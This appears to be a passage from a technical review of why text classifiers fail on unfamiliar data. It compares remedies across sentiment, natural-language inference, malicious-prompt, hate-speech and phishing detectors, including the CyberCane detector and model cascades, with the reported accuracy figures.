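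Removing a cue can greatly reduce accuracy if the cue is part of the task. Ravuru and Srivastava's tests found no shortcuts on IMDB reviews, but they applied the remedies to sentiment words anyway. Last-layer retraining barely changed accuracy on IMDB but lowered it on tweets from 79.0% to 75.3%. LEACE, which erases the directions associated with the chosen cues from the encoder's vectors, lowered accuracy on IMDB from 92.1% to 72.2%. These results come from a single run of each method.

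### Seven fixes for malicious-prompt classifiers

Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test was a harder trial because the left-out datasets differ from the training data in many unknown ways. The table shows how much each of seven standard fixes changed the overall result on left-out datasets. The last fix used Gemma 3 27B, and the others used Llama 3.1 8B.

| Fix | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Training features so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
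| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving every dataset equal weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of equal weights | −0.5 |
| Giving every type of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Deleting 22 features identified as shortcuts | +0.7 |

None of the remedies tried came close to eliminating the gap of about 8 points in AUC between familiar and left-out datasets. The result for balancing the two classes is uninformative because Fomin's standard classifier already balanced them.

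Accuracy changed little on average but substantially on individual datasets. Removing the 16 directions that identify datasets raised accuracy on LLMail by 21 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Removing 16 random directions changed the average by only 0.02 points, so the dataset-identifying directions must also carry information about attacks. That is plausible for InjecAgent, whose tool-output format identifies the dataset and is also relevant to whether an instruction is an injection.

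These linear classifiers are only indirect evidence about fine-tuned encoders, but the contrast with UNMASK makes sense. HANS tests a cue that the remedies targeted, and the CivilComments test data come from the same collection as the training data. The left-out datasets contain new formats and kinds of attack, which reweighting old prompts cannot supply.

### Is the fault in the encoder or the head?

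A classifier can fail because its encoder loses the information needed for the right answer, or because its head doesn't use it. To find out which, Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned encoders on MNLI, froze them and computed the pooled vectors for several other test sets. They then trained a new linear classifier on part of each test set's vectors, using the correct labels, and tested it on the rest. High accuracy means the classes are linearly separable, so a different linear head could tell them apart. The table shows the results for BERT.

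| Test set | Original head (%) | New linear classifier (%) | New classifier, shuffled labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 42.6 | 97.4 | 51.5 |
| HANS | 65.0 | 95.6 | 56.2 |
| SICK (everyday scenes) | 56.4 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| MNLI pairs with an irrelevant negation added | 56.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 |

The last column shows the method's score when there is nothing to learn, and scores with the real labels were much higher. One BERT run scored 67.6% on HANS and another 52.8%, but their vectors were almost equally separable (95.5% and 95.0%). Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder has learned the task in a way that generalizes, but that the head's decision boundaries are in the wrong places for unfamiliar texts.

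This interpretation may overstate what the encoder captures. HANS consists of 30 sentence types, and within most types every pair has the same label. A linear classifier can learn that pairs starting with "if" are not entailments without working out whether one sentence follows from the other. The numerical pairs also follow fixed patterns. A stricter test would train the new head on some sentence types and test it on others. The results still show that BERT's vectors keep much more information about sentence structure than is apparent from its answers.

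Sometimes a new classification head would be of little use because the problem is in the encoder. Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT to recognize duplicate questions and tested it on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. A new linear classifier scored only 61.4%, compared with 57.2% with shuffled labels.

Even where the information is present and the head has few weights to retrain, the developer needs labels from the new source to know which head to choose. Suppose a matrix $V$ gives $Vh = 0$ for the vector $h$ of every MNLI pair but not for the vectors of HANS pairs. The heads $W$ and $W + V$ then produce identical scores on MNLI and different scores on HANS, so no amount of MNLI data can show which is better. Real vectors satisfy this condition only approximately. Three directions account for about 77% of the variation in BERT's vectors for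 MNLI and HANS, so the training labels provide little information about how to use many of the others.

The UNMASK results fit this explanation. Retraining BERT's head on balanced MNLI pairs did not improve performance on HANS, although there is a head that classifies HANS well. Retraining the head was the best method on CivilComments, where the retraining and test comments come from the same collection.

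### Ten questions and a decision tree

Another approach is to limit the input to the trained part of the system. In Girón and colleagues' checklist method, a larger language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur or calls for violence, and whether the writer endorses the hateful message or merely quotes it. The model answers each question separately and is never asked whether the text is hate speech. A decision tree trained on a labelled dataset then turns the ten answers into a score.

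Ten yes-or-no answers allow only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and two texts with the same answers always get the same score. The tree therefore can't learn that a particular word or format is typical of hateful posts in one dataset. It can still learn how that dataset's annotators treat, say, slurs in posts that don't attack anyone. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning for Mistral 7B. "Others" is the average AUC on the four datasets not used in training.

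| Training dataset | Fine-tuned: own | Checklist: own | Fine-tuned: others | Checklist: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.890 | 0.885 |
| HateXplain | 0.925 | 0.826 | 0.862 | 0.885 |
| Stormfront | 0.945 | 0.888 | 0.796 | 0.854 |

With Mistral 7B, the checklist lowered the score on the original test in all three cases and raised the score on other datasets in two. Mistral 7B was one of the models with results more favorable to the checklist. Across all eight language models and three training datasets, the checklist beat fine-tuning on other datasets in 8 of 24 comparisons, none of them after training on Measuring Hate Speech. Girón and colleagues emphasize relative AUC, which favors the checklist more clearly, but partly because it divides by the checklist's lower score on the original test.

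With any language model of 3 billion parameters or more, the checklist did better on other datasets than all four fine-tuned encoders, though much of that advantage comes from the larger model. In most cases, the checklist also did better than a direct question to the same model. For example, it raised Mistral 7B's AUC on HateXplain from 0.621 to 0.797. However, the checklist prompts included explanations and worked examples that the direct question lacked, so the improvement may not come entirely from splitting the task into ten parts.

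On one graphics card, Mistral 7B answers ten questions about each text in 0.6 seconds, so a million texts take about a week. If the forum's rules changed, only the tree would need retraining.

### Comparing email only with known phishing

Hakim and colleagues designed a detector called CyberCane for organizations without labelled legitimate mail of their own, the situation in which trained classifiers flagged about a fifth of legitimate emails instead of the intended 1%. It stores vectors of known phishing emails and measures how closely a new email resembles them. If $\sigma_1$ is the highest similarity and $\bar\sigma$ is the average of the three highest, the main part of the score is

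$$n = 0.65\,\sigma_1 + 0.35\,\bar\sigma$$

Simple rules, such as checks for urgent language or password requests, can raise the score further. Legitimate mail only sets the threshold, so an unusual collection of it can't distort the score. A second version also scores each segment of about 500 characters and uses the highest result. The table shows how both versions perform on DataPhish 2025, with thresholds meant to flag 1% of legitimate mail.

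| Legitimate mail used for the threshold | Whole email: false positives (%) | Whole email: phishing caught (%) | Segments: false positives (%) | Segments: phishing caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 5.4 | 86.4 | 2.7 | 82.0 |
| CEAS | 1.4 | 78.4 | 1.2 | 77.1 |
| Ling-Spam | 26.9 | 94.7 | 9.9 | 88.9 |

With SpamAssassin, the whole-email version cut false positives to about a quarter of the trained classifiers' rate, but it missed 14% of phishing, compared with 2% or less for the trained classifiers. When the researchers replaced its embeddings with word frequencies, false positives stayed low, at 4.5%, so the improvement came from comparing emails only with phishing. The embeddings did improve recall. In a separate test on phishing rewritten by language models, the embedding version caught 88% and the word-frequency version caught 27%.

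The method improved how well a threshold set on old mail works on new mail. It doesn't rank emails much better than a trained classifier. With thresholds chosen on the new mail to give 5% false positives, it caught 86.4% of phishing, and the two trained classifiers caught 85.2% and 86.7%. When the legitimate mail didn't change, the method had no threshold advantage and caught 4 to 6 percentage points less phishing than trained classifiers.

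An attacker can also make phishing harder to detect by adding ordinary text. When Hakim and colleagues padded each phishing email with an equal length of legitimate text, recall fell from 86.4% to 51.7% for the whole-email version but only from 82.0% to 71.7% for the segment version. New kinds of phishing remain a problem for both versions. Adding up to 50 recent phishing emails to the whole-email version's stored collection raised its recall by less than one percentage point.

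### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A cascade uses a small classifier for most texts and sends only the doubtful ones to a larger model. Hakim and colleagues tried this with CyberCane and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss. CyberCane sent gpt-oss every email that scored above a lower "review" threshold, and the system raised an alarm only if both models classified the email as phishing.

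With the Ling-Spam threshold, the cascade reduced false positives from 26.9% to 4.7%. Across the three sources of legitimate mail, they ranged from 2.7% to 4.7%, above the 2% limit that the researchers had set in advance. The review threshold also transferred badly. It should have sent about 8% of legitimate mail to the larger model, but it sent between 14% and 54%, which undermines both the savings and the privacy that a cascade is supposed to provide. Because both models had to agree, the larger one could not catch any phishing that CyberCane had scored as safe. Any cascade has this weakness if its first classifier makes confident mistakes.

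Using a stronger model for every email worked better. Llama 3.3 70B, with instructions but no training on email, caught 83.7% of the phishing with 0.2% false positives, and combining it with CyberCane did not help in most settings. Llama took 4.6 seconds per email, compared with 0.2 seconds for CyberCane on a local processor, and cost $64 per million emails, or about $230 a year for a hospital with 10,000 emails a day. Privacy is the greater obstacle because the model has to read every email, but a hospital with suitable hardware could run it locally.
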